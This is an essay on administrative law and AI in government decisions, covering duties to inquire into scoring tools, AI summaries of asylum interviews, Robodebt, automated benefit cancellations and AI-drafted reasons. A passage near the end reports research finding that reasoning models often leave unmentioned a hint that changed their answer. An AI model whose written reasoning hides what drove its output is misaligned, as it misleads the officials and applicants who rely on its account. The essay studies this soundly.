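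The House of Lords ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside*. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. As Huq explains, the minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

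The duty to inquire is limited. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III argued that the government had not consulted widely enough about where to rebury him, and they lost. The court said that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to look into and how far. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed.

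In *Balajigari* (2019), a later immigration case, the court added that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is for them to have the relevant information. This helps the cleaner, because the council's power to relieve hardship is broad.

### Does the duty extend to the tool?

In an ordinary *Tameside* claim, the missing information is about the case. The cleaner could say that the officer should have asked about her son or opened the hospital letter. Huq argued in December 2026 that if AI materially influences a decision, the *Tameside* duty should also require the authority to make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The extent of those inquiries would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

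Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, would go further still. Huq reports that Craig thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that the usual test of whether any reasonable authority could have been satisfied is strict enough. Alternatively, Craig suggests that courts review decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

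Huq replies that the existing test is sufficient. What an official needs to know depends on the circumstances, and if he relies heavily on a recommendation, the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision. The authority would then have to find out more about that reliability, even though the court's test had not changed.

The disagreement matters most when an agency has done some testing, but not much. Suppose the council once tested its tool on 300 old files, and the tool agreed with past officers in 85 per cent of them. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, a court might well accept that a reasonable council could be satisfied with that. A more searching court could ask why the council compared the tool with past officers instead of checking who was entitled, and whether the 300 files included any carers. If the council had done no testing, it would probably struggle to defend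 its decision on either view.

Someone has to check a risk-scoring tool before officers rely on it, even though nobody expects ministers to test the accuracy of civil servants before taking their advice. Departments select and supervise their staff, and an officer cannot question a risk score as a minister can question an adviser. The case for checking is weaker for low-stakes uses, and it would be absurd to require a validation study for a program that sorts letters by postcode.

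Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt because it applies an accepted duty to a new kind of information. It also gives agencies a sensible choice. An officer who reads the whole file and reaches his own view relies less on the score, so he needs to know less about how good it is, while an agency that wants its officers to save time by trusting the score should have to know much more.

### What an official would need to know

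The most basic fact a decision-maker must know is what the tool's output measures, which corresponds to Lord Diplock's point about asking the right question. A score that predicts fraud does not measure whether a tenant needs help with her rent. In the NEH case, the statute directed the chairperson to support work reflecting the country's diversity, so Fox's question to ChatGPT was close to the opposite of the one Congress had set.

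The officer also needs the error rate in a form he can use, such as the share of flagged applicants who are in fact entitled. Suppose a vendor advertises that its tool is 90 per cent accurate. Of 1,000 tenants who apply, 50 are not entitled to a payment. The tool correctly flags 45 of those 50, but it also flags 95 of the 950 who are entitled. It is right about 900 of the 1,000, as advertised, but 95 of the 140 people it flagged, or 68 per cent, should be paid. An officer who knows only the vendor's figure would probably assume that a flagged tenant has a 90 per cent chance of being ineligible, when the chance is actually 32 per cent.

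An average can hide large differences between groups. If the tool performs much worse for tenants who care for a disabled relative, the officer deciding the cleaner's case needs to know that more than he needs the overall figure. He also needs to know what the tool did not take into account, so that he can check it himself. If it never reads attachments, for example, he should open the hospital letter.

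Finally, the information must describe the version in use, including any instructions to a language model, because a few words in a prompt can greatly change the results. If Fox had asked whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose, he would probably have received far fewer yes answers.

### Can the agency know it for the official?

No benefits officer could find all this out alone, and it would be wasteful for each of forty officers to try. The tool's error rate is the same whichever officer handles the case, so a specialist team can measure it once. *Tameside* allows this because the duty to make reasonable inquiries falls on the public authority, and a council can make them through its staff or an outside expert.

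A public body cannot simply rely on the vendor's assurances. In *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal also held that South Wales Police had breached its statutory duty to consider equality, because it had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court understood why the manufacturer wanted to keep its training data secret for commercial reasons, but said that this did not relieve the police of their own duty. The decision shows that a court can expect a public body to investigate a tool made by somebody else, but it does not prove Huq's argument, because it rests on equality legislation and not on *Tameside*.

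The person who decides does not automatically count as knowing what the agency knows. In a 2005 case about a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as knowing everything the department's officials knew. *Carltona* lets an official decide for a minister, but it does not attribute the official's knowledge to the minister. Officials can brief a minister with a summary, as long as it includes whatever the law requires the minister to consider.

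By the same reasoning, a validation report in the IT department would not help a benefits officer who had never heard of it. The council could show that it had investigated the tool, but not that he had given the score an appropriate weight. The council could put a page beside the score explaining what the score predicts, how often people with that score turn out to be entitled, which groups the tool handles badly and which documents it has not processed. He does not need the full report or the source code.

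## What counts as considering the individual case?

An official with a discretion must also consider the individual case before deciding it. The benefits officer could learn all this about the tool and still know very little about the cleaner. The best-known account of what considering a case involves comes from an Australian dispute about a bridge.

### Four hundred letters and one day

Thomas and Wendy Chapman were developing a marina on Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, and the plans included a bridge to replace the ferry. Aboriginal groups asked Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, to protect the area. He could ban building work there, but only after considering an expert's report and any representations from the public attached to it. The statute did not let him delegate this task.

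The report, by Professor Cheryl Saunders, arrived on Friday 8 July 1994 with more than 400 representations. A temporary ban was due to expire that Sunday. Tickner spent Friday in or near Sydney, while almost all the representations were in his Canberra office. An adviser went through them and spoke to him about them. On Saturday he banned construction of the bridge for 25 years.

In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the ban was invalid, partly because the public notice had been too vague and partly because the minister had not considered the representations. His lawyers argued that he had considered them by reading the Saunders report and relying on his adviser's opinion that it adequately reflected them. Chief Justice Black disagreed, saying that considering a representation involves "an active intellectual process directed at that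 representation". The minister had directed his mind at the report instead, but the statute also required him to consider the representations, however well the report reflected them.

Some of the most important evidence was in two sealed envelopes marked not to be read by men. A female adviser read them and assured Tickner that they supported the report. He relied heavily on the women's claims when he made the ban, and the judges held that relying on her assurance was not enough either.

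### When an official may rely on a summary

The High Court of Australia had said nine years earlier that a minister is not expected to read everything, in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), which concerned Aboriginal claims to land in the Northern Territory. A mining company and its partners had found a rich uranium deposit there. A commissioner recommended granting the land without realising how badly this would affect the company, which then wrote to the government to correct him. When a new minister made the decision, the department had left the correction out of its summary.

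Chief Justice Gibbs thought a minister could reasonably rely on his department's summary, even if it left out insignificant facts. But if he relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he is bound to consider, he has not considered that fact and his decision is unlawful, even if he trusted his staff in good faith. Justice Brennan described the facts an official must bring to mind as the "salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter".

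In *Tickner*, Justice Kiefel took the stricter view that the minister had to know what the representations said. She wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because he would then be considering somebody else's view of them. Later in her judgment, she accepted that he need not read each one himself if his staff gave him a "full account" of the contents. She therefore objected more to shortened versions than to help from staff.

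Black took a position between these two, which depended on the kind of document. Staff could sort the representations into categories, group identical letters and summarise technical papers such as financial documents. Some representations could perhaps be summarised effectively, but others made their point through photographs or their form, and the minister would have to see those himself. The effort required also varied with a document's length, content and relevance.

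The statutes explain part of the difference. The Act in *Tickner* expressly required the minister to consider the representations and barred him from delegating the task, whereas the Act in *Peko-Wallsend* allowed delegation. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia applied the *Tickner* test to a minister's general power to cancel visas, and accepted summaries that were accurate and sufficiently comprehensive. The court also said that summarising an argument is riskier than summarising facts, because the argument may lose its force.

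For most officials, *Peko-Wallsend* is the safer guide to what courts will demand. The English Court of Appeal also cited it in the 2005 kava-kava case. But Kiefel's view is a warning to anyone whose statute requires them to consider what a person has actually submitted.

### Summaries that software writes

The cleaner's hospital letter, which the half-page summary left out, shows how the two views differ. Under *Peko-Wallsend*, a court would ask whether the letter contained a material fact that the officer was bound to consider. It probably did, because it explains why she cannot easily take on more hours, and the council's power exists to help tenants in need. If the summary had mentioned her son, the officer might have been entitled to rely on it. On Kiefel's view, even that summary would probably not have been enough if the law required him to consider her submissions themselves.

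The *Peko-Wallsend* test is hard to apply in practice because it requires comparing the summary with the file, which an officer who has read only the summary cannot do. He might notice a false statement because it looks odd, but nothing in the summary would alert him to an omission. He could ask a language model whether it left anything out, but a model that treated the letter as unimportant the first time may do so again.

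Britain's Home Office now uses summaries of this kind in asylum cases. Much of an asylum claim depends on what the applicant said in an interview, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. The department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarise the transcript for the caseworker.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots in 2024, which covered 334 cases with an AI summary tool and 95 without it. Caseworkers who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions, found similar quality in both groups, and did not trace any faulty decision to the tool.

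That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because specialists had checked every summary before the caseworkers in the pilot saw it and had removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. If the tool made mistakes at the same rate in ordinary use, 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty, and the caseworkers would have to notice the errors themselves.

The pilot version also made mistakes hard to notice, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the tool simple. Only 26 users replied to a survey after the first phase, and 23 per cent of them, about six caseworkers, were not fully confident in the summaries.

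The department made the tool available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Drawing on answers to freedom of information requests, Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that specialists had since checked 203 live summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The figures do not account for the other 19. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that 0.3 per cent of summaries were checked between April and July.

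The failure rate of 22 per cent may not measure the same thing as the pilot's 9 per cent. A live summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case or gives it a low score for factual consistency. According to Illingworth, a separate relevance score covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, and a low relevance score cannot fail it. Some summaries with serious omissions will presumably fail as unhelpful. But under *Peko-Wallsend*, omitting an important fact is the fault most likely to make a decision unlawful, so it is strange that the marking scheme does not treat it as a reason to fail a summary.

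The government says the summary is only an aid. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. If caseworkers do this, an omission from the summary should not make a decision unlawful on either Australian view. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker may read the two documents without comparing them.

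Whether caseworkers read everything is harder to establish. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, and infers that the tool saves time only insofar as caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That is possible, but people also read faster when they know what a document is about, and 49 minutes is long enough to read a great deal. To find out, the department could test whether caseworkers who used the summary can recall important facts that appear only in the transcript.

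Asylum interviews are also unusually hard to summarise, because a claim may depend on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. Suppose an Iranian woman gives two different years for her arrest, then explains on page 31 that she took one of them from the Iranian calendar. An accurate summary might report both years but omit the explanation, and a caseworker who relied on it would probably conclude that she was lying.

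The applicant could spot that omission, but Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office neither tells applicants about the tool nor lets them see or correct its summaries. The Home Office could remedy this by showing her the summary before the decision, or by building an index instead of a summary. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group and reported by the immigration law website EIN, the tool writes new text rather than simply organising the original. An index entry reading "explains the two dates, page 31" would send the caseworker to the applicant's own words.

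### Robodebt: a debt calculated from an average

A summary may leave out part of a person's case. The Australian welfare scheme Robodebt went much further by replacing evidence about each person with an assumption.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with their tax office records. Those records often covered a whole year without showing when the person had earned the money. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system could divide the income evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

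Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no income. Her average for the year is

$$\frac{(13 \times 2{,}000) + (13 \times 0)}{26} = 1{,}000$$

so the system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She correctly received A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in total. With an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only

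$$500 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 50$$

a fortnight, or A$650 in total. The government therefore demands A$5,850 from her, although she declared her income honestly and owes nothing.

The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount all year is wrong. That assumption is least likely to be true of people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

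In November 2019 a court declared one of these debts invalid. Deanna Amato had challenged the debt, and before trial the government agreed to orders stating that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed it. Because the government conceded, the court did not give a full judgment on the scheme. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts.

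The *Amato* orders add to *Tickner* by showing that considering a case takes suitable evidence as well as attention. An official who studied the woman's average for an hour would have been no better informed than the computer, because an average does not show when she worked. He would have needed her payslips or her employer's records, so having a human review Robodebt's calculation would not have made it lawful.

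In 2023 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the commission's conclusion that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Officers had previously investigated mismatches themselves and could notice that someone had worked for only half the year.

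### A new discretion and an unchanged computer system

Two years after that inquiry reported, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, found another automated system cancelling benefits unlawfully. This time the fault lay in software that nobody had updated after Parliament changed the law, rather than in the calculation.

Australian jobseekers must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments in return for their benefits. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the agency cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

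Until 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet these obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment passed that April gave the decision-maker discretion instead. From then on, somebody had to consider the jobseeker's circumstances and decide whether to impose the penalty, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically.

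The system cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way before the head of the employment department stopped it in July 2024. It then cancelled another 45 under a related provision that the department was slower to suspend. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations contrary to law. The department had not properly consulted its operational staff or the agency that made the payments when drafting the amendment. Quality checks had missed the error, and officials were slow to stop the cancellations after discovering it. The finding is an ombudsman's opinion, not a court judgment, but the department accepted all the recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

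Under the framework, staff in these cases were supposed to check whether a jobseeker in the penalty zone had a reasonable excuse. But the new law also required a judgment about whether to cancel the payment if there was no excuse, and the software skipped it. Suppose a man misses an appointment because he overslept. He has no reasonable excuse, but he has just left hospital and would lose his room if his payment stopped. Under the new law, an officer could decide not to cancel it. To show that it considered a case, an agency must therefore show that a person considered the choice the statute gives, not merely that a person was involved.

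The quality checks may have missed the error because the system was doing what its designers had intended. Testing software against its specification will not reveal that the specification is out of date. Someone has to compare the specification with the current statute, looking in particular for places where "must" has become "may".

### Is individual attention worth the cost?

Reading files takes a lot of time. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, according to figures Illingworth cites. If the tool really saved 23 minutes on each, it would save about 6,700 hours a month. Faster decisions also help applicants, who may wait a long time to learn whether they can stay.

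In *Tickner*, the minister's lawyers made a similar argument about urgency. Black rejected it because difficulty in one case was no reason to weaken a duty that applied in every case. Kiefel's reason was that the government had largely caused the shortage of time by being slow to appoint someone to write the report.

Courts do not require officials to spend the same effort on everything. They allow staff to sort papers, group identical letters and leave out trivial facts, and software can do much of this. An agency can also save time on applications it intends to approve, since successful applicants rarely need a court to check that somebody read their files.

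Individual attention also does not always take as much staff time as agencies suppose. The 964 jobseekers lost their payments over a little more than two years. One officer spending an hour on each case would have needed a little over half a year. The payment was already below the poverty line, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought that losing it could be "catastrophic" for an individual.

Agencies can also misjudge which decisions deserve attention. Canada's government sorts its automated systems into four levels of impact and requires a human to make the final decision only at the higher levels. Daly notes in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact under that scheme, because its decisions were reversible. The government can cancel a debt, but by then the person may have borrowed money or gone without food to pay it.

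Human inconsistency is a better argument for automation, and people also overlook things. A caseworker on her sixth transcript of the day might miss the explanation on page 31 that a language model might include. The Home Office evaluation did not report how often caseworkers miss important facts without the tool, so it cannot show whether the summaries are worse than the reading they may replace. If models miss fewer, that would be a good reason to have one check the caseworker's work, for example by listing facts in the transcript that her draft decision does not mention.

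But Robodebt was consistent too, since it applied the same false assumption to everyone whose income it averaged. Agencies can also make human officers more consistent through guidance, training and second opinions on difficult files.

An officer can consider a case fully and still decide it wrongly. A legislature that cares more about speed and uniformity can replace the discretion with a fixed rule and accept that the rule will sometimes be harsh. Australia had such a rule for jobseekers until 2022, but Parliament chose to give it up, and the agencies had no power to keep it.

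## What reasons must be given when software shaped the decision?

Officials who have considered a case often try to show it by giving reasons. In the invented case, the council gave the cleaner a four-word reason, "insufficient evidence of need", which its software had written.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the majority explained that reasons help to show the person affected that officials considered her arguments, and help her decide whether to challenge the result. They also let a court see the reasoning it has to review, and having to write them makes officials examine their own thinking more carefully. A language model can write a letter that informs the applicant and gives the court something to read, but the officer who signs it may never have had to examine his own thinking.

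### When officials must explain themselves

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. A statute may require them, as Sales explains, and courts usually imply a duty where an official acts much as a judge would, or where fairness calls for it. The leading case on fairness is *Doody*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993. The Home Secretary fixed the minimum time that people convicted of murder would serve as punishment. Judges advised him, but he did not tell the prisoners what the advice was or why he had departed from it.

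The House of Lords held that the minister must do both. It rejected the government's argument that a prisoner already knew the facts of his crime and could work out the reasoning for himself, because he did not know what the minister had made of those facts. The Lords added that without reasons he had almost no way to tell whether the minister had made a mistake that a court could correct.

Both points help the cleaner. She knows how much rent she owes but not how the officer assessed it, and judicial review is her only way to challenge his decision. The council would reply that it handles thousands of small payments and cannot explain each one at length. A court might accept that as a reason for short letters, but probably not for uninformative ones when someone could lose her home.

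Canadian law does not require reasons for every decision either. It tends to require them if the person had a right to take part in the process, if the decision would seriously affect her, or if she can appeal. In *Vavilov*, an official relied on a ten-page report by a junior analyst to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The judges examined the analyst's reasoning and found that it did not justify the cancellation.

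Under *Vavilov*, officials must justify a decision to the person it affects, not merely reach one that could be justified. If their letter doesn't do this, they cannot rely on internal records that the person never saw. Judges will read the letter in light of the file and do not expect perfection, but they will not ordinarily fill a basic gap with their own reasons. Officials have a heavier duty to explain when the consequences are serious, as Daly emphasises in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*. A Canadian council could not defend an unexplained refusal by producing the risk score for the first time in court.

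American courts uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, a rule that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The commission found no fraud and accepted that they had paid a fair price. But it refused to let them convert those shares into shares in the new company, as other holders could, saying it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

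The Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. By then the commission had a better argument, drawn from its long experience of how managers control reorganisations. The justices would not uphold the order for that reason, because they could judge it only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". Congress had given the judgment to the commission, and a court that supplied the missing reasoning would be making the judgment itself. The commission later reached the same result and explained it more fully, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

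Elsewhere, legislation often determines whether officials must give reasons and what those reasons must contain. European legal systems, including those of Denmark, Germany and France, commonly require public bodies to state the legal basis for their decisions (Slosser, 2022). When an Australian statute requires written reasons, officials must set out their findings on the important facts and refer to the evidence for those findings (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*).

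### How the score arose and why the officer refused

An agency can give an applicant a great deal of information about its software without giving her a reason for its decision. According to Brandes, Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* distinguishes explaining how a decision was made from giving reasons why it was made. The agency would explain a score by describing which facts went into the model and how the model processed them. To give a reason, it would connect the facts of the case to the legal test and justify the result.

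Suppose the council sends the cleaner this notice:

> We have refused your application for a hardship payment. The factors that most influenced your assessment were: changes of address in the past year (2); months of rent arrears (3).

This explains the score poorly because it omits the weights and the cut-off, and it gives no reason for the decision. Even if the council printed the whole formula, she would not learn why a tenant with three months of arrears does not need help with her rent, whether the officer accepted that her hours had halved, or whether he had read the hospital letter.

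Compare a notice that an officer might write after reading the file:

> We accept that your hours have fallen by half and that you care for your son on weekdays. But your bank statements show savings of £4,000, and you owe £2,700 in rent. We normally pay only people who cannot clear their arrears themselves.

She can now answer that the £4,000 belongs to her mother, or ask the council to make an exception because she will need the money for next month's rent. A court could check the findings against the file. The notice contains nothing about software, which is fine if the officer gave the score no weight. If the score influenced him, he has left out one of his reasons, and she cannot respond to it.

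Organisations can follow a form carefully and still omit the reason. EU law requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when restricting their content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from a public database, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, nothing in the free text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and platforms are not public officials. Still, a council that designed its letters around boxes for "rule", "main factors" and "outcome" could easily leave out the same explanation.

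### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Courts are wary of reasons that officials produce after someone challenges a decision, because even an honest official may reshape his reasoning to meet the challenge. Sales explains that an English official who had to give reasons at the time cannot ordinarily expand or change them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. If he gave none at the time, a court may accept an explanation in later letters. It may also refuse a remedy if adequate reasons arrived before the hearing, since ordering the agency to give them would then serve no purpose.

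The American rule is stricter, as the government's attempt to end DACA shows. DACA gave people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and other benefits. In 2017 the attorney general concluded that the programme was unlawful, for reasons that concerned the benefits. Elaine Duke, the acting homeland security secretary, then ended the whole programme in a short memorandum. She did not discuss keeping the protection from deportation without the benefits, or what would happen to people who had planned their education and careers around the programme.

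Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a more detailed memorandum in 2018. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court disregarded it and judged the decision on Duke's reasons, as Lawfare recounts. The government argued that treating protection and benefits as linked was reasonable. The Court answered that perhaps it was, but that a valid reason for linking them "does not establish that DHS considered that option". It found the decision unlawful and sent it back. An agency may later elaborate on the reasons it gave but may not add new ones.

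Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. According to the Federalist Society, he thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memorandum, which he found a reasonable explanation of the decision. If agencies could always supply their reasons later, they would have less reason to think through the alternatives before acting, though it does seem wasteful to make an agency start again when a responsible official has already given a good explanation.

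Suppose the council's lawyers tell the court that the cleaner's recent moves raised doubts about whether she lived at the address. Under *Regents* that would be a new reason, because the refusal letter concerned only need. If the council had kept that day's version of the model, it could run it again and might accurately explain how much each fact added to her score. But that would not explain why the officer followed the score.

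Sales suggests that in principle courts should be more willing to accept reasons given after the fact for automated decisions, because many systems cannot give reasons immediately without losing their speed. He would still want courts to examine such reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the output. That caution matters more now that a language model can write a justification in seconds, because staff at a council that loses one argument can ask for another that fits the same file.

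A later explanation may be true, but as Brandes points out, a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. The council should therefore keep the draft, the final letter and a record of when the officer approved each.

### Letters that a language model drafts

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service for disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool takes the hearing transcript and documents, then recommends an outcome with a supporting analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The department expected the work to take five minutes instead of three hours.

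A referee probably could not check the analysis against a long transcript in five minutes, although one who had conducted the hearing might remember the evidence. The plan also makes disagreeing with a draft more trouble than accepting it, because the department investigates the discrepancy whenever a referee revises one. Experts quoted in press reports also worried about appeals. A Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own, so if the model's draft includes a made-up fact and the referee signs it, the claimant may struggle to get the error corrected.

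A British tax judge has described a more careful way to use AI. Judge McNall disclosed in a 2025 ruling, *VP Evans v HMRC*, that he had used it to help produce the decision, Legal Futures reported. The only issue was whether the tax authority had to hand over documents. He thought the case suitable because he was deciding it on written arguments, had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He accepted responsibility for the text and said the judgment he applied "has been entirely mine", according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* (2025).

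Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, notes that the judge was satisfied the AI's summaries were accurate, and cautions against comparing the ruling with a decision on the substance of a dispute. The ruling is also the judge's account of his own work and does not decide a challenge to AI-drafted reasons. The benefits officer could not give a similar account, because the cleaner's claim depends on evidence and the officer had not read all of it.

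Some bad drafts are easy to challenge. Pasquale cites court orders, drafted with AI by staff of two US federal judges, that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The Canadian researcher whose refusal letter listed job duties she had never performed could point to a similar mistake. Courts can address these errors under existing doctrine because the reasons do not match the file.

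Canadian courts can also find a decision unjustified when it cites real but irrelevant authorities. In a 2025 case brought by a woman named Pepa, the Supreme Court of Canada found that an immigration tribunal had not justified its decision. Mondaq's *Don't Just Do It—Justify It* explains that the tribunal had relied on precedents about an outdated provision or different facts, without showing why they mattered. The case did not involve AI, but the same test would apply to a decision letter that a model had filled with plausible citations.

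A draft that fits the evidence is harder to challenge, even if it leaves out what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

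Much newer models have replaced both, and those percentages may not apply to them. But the council could run a similar test on its own system by having the model draft a decision on the cleaner's file twice, once with a risk score of 82 and once with a score of 20, leaving everything else unchanged. If the recommendation changes from refusal to payment but neither letter mentions the score, the letters do not disclose what determined the outcome.

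Even if a model passed this test, its draft might accurately explain why it recommended refusal but not why the officer agreed. The officer might have signed because he had forty files to finish.

### Is a good letter evidence that anyone thought?

Lawyers disagree about whether software's role in a decision should matter if the reasons are good. On one view, adequate reasons are enough, whoever or whatever wrote them. Civil servants have long drafted letters for ministers, and in *Vavilov* the judges were content to examine a junior analyst's report. In *Mehrara*, where the officer had used software that offers ready-made wording, the court simply compared her reasons with the evidence.

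AI may also improve the letters. In *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, on Administrative Law Matters, Paul Daly repeats his earlier suggestion that it could help officials write clearer and better-justified reasons than they could alone. The cleaner would find a page that deals with her evidence easier to contest than four words. Pasquale reports that the law professor Adam Samaha defends even rubber-stamping in some circumstances, as a way for overloaded officials to reach decent decisions at a tolerable cost.

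Pasquale thinks that in many cases a human should state the reasons. He rejects the comparison between a model and a law clerk, partly because a model only predicts words and has no experience of the hardship a refusal can cause. This is not a very persuasive legal objection, because courts do not test officials for empathy, and a description of how a model works does not settle whether it has analysed a file well.

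His other argument applies however good the model is. Where the law requires an official to consider the case personally, as in *Tickner v Chapman*, someone else's reasons do not meet the requirement, even if they are excellent. Daly partly agrees, since he warns that a lazy decision-maker may let AI make the decision as well as write it up.

There is also a problem of proof. A specific, well-argued letter used to be good evidence that someone had studied the file, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Suppose a court starts out thinking it equally likely that an officer did or did not consider a case. Suppose also that 95 per cent of officers who consider a file write a letter that deals with the main evidence, but only 10 per cent of those who do not consider it manage to. The probability that the author of such a letter considered the case is then

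$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{(0.5 \times 0.95) + (0.5 \times 0.10)} \approx 0.90$$

Now give every officer software that drafts such letters, so that 90 per cent of those who have not considered the file can send one too. The probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{(0.5 \times 0.95) + (0.5 \times 0.90)} \approx 0.51$$

The figures are invented, but they show how a good letter can become almost worthless as evidence that an official thought about the case, while remaining just as useful to the applicant. A bad letter would still count against the agency, because a court can set aside a decision for inadequate reasons without finding out who wrote them.

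Courts sometimes look behind reasons that seem acceptable. In 2019 the US Supreme Court found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext, according to Lawfare. The notices that ended the humanities grants also omitted the real grounds, which emerged from documents and testimony. Someone refused a small payment will rarely have such evidence. Checking the format of the council's records would not help her either. Brandes built automated checks for decision records and found that a false record could pass all of them.

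The sceptics are right that courts should give a well-written letter less weight as proof that an official considered the case, but it does not follow that officials should stop using AI to draft. They could preserve much of the value of writing reasons by recording their own findings before seeing any recommendation or draft. The benefits officer could write a note of two or three sentences: "Accept hours halved and care for son. Savings of £4,000 cover the arrears." The model could then turn his note into a clear letter for him to check.

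Writing a note first would take the officer a few minutes per file and would require him to decide before the software gave him an answer. If the cleaner challenged the refusal, the council could produce a note written before the draft existed. An officer who had not read the file could still invent a note, but he would have to commit to facts she could check.

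## How have courts told consideration from rubber-stamping?

A claimant who says that an official signed without thinking has to prove the official's state of mind, usually without being able to question him. Courts have accepted indirect evidence: how much time the official had, what he did with the draft in front of him, and how he or his office decided other cases. The leading judgments on time and drafts are Australian and apply the "active intellectual process" test from *Tickner*. American courts have said more about patterns across decisions.

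### Forty-three minutes for two visas

Mr Taulahi came to Australia from Tonga at 12, and Mr Carrascalao came from East Timor at seven. Both had criminal records, past links to motorcycle gangs, and children who were Australian citizens. In 2016 the immigration minister cancelled their visas on character grounds. At 4:15 pm on 14 December a court set those decisions aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The minister cancelled both visas again that evening, while the men were still in detention.

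In *Carrascalao*, the Federal Court of Australia used government emails to work out how long the minister had spent on two visa cancellations. His Brisbane office received the papers at 7:37 and 7:43 pm, about 370 pages on Carrascalao and 330 on Taulahi, and staff then had to print them. He cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8:18 and Carrascalao's at 8:25. Allowing a few minutes for printing, the judges calculated that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases.

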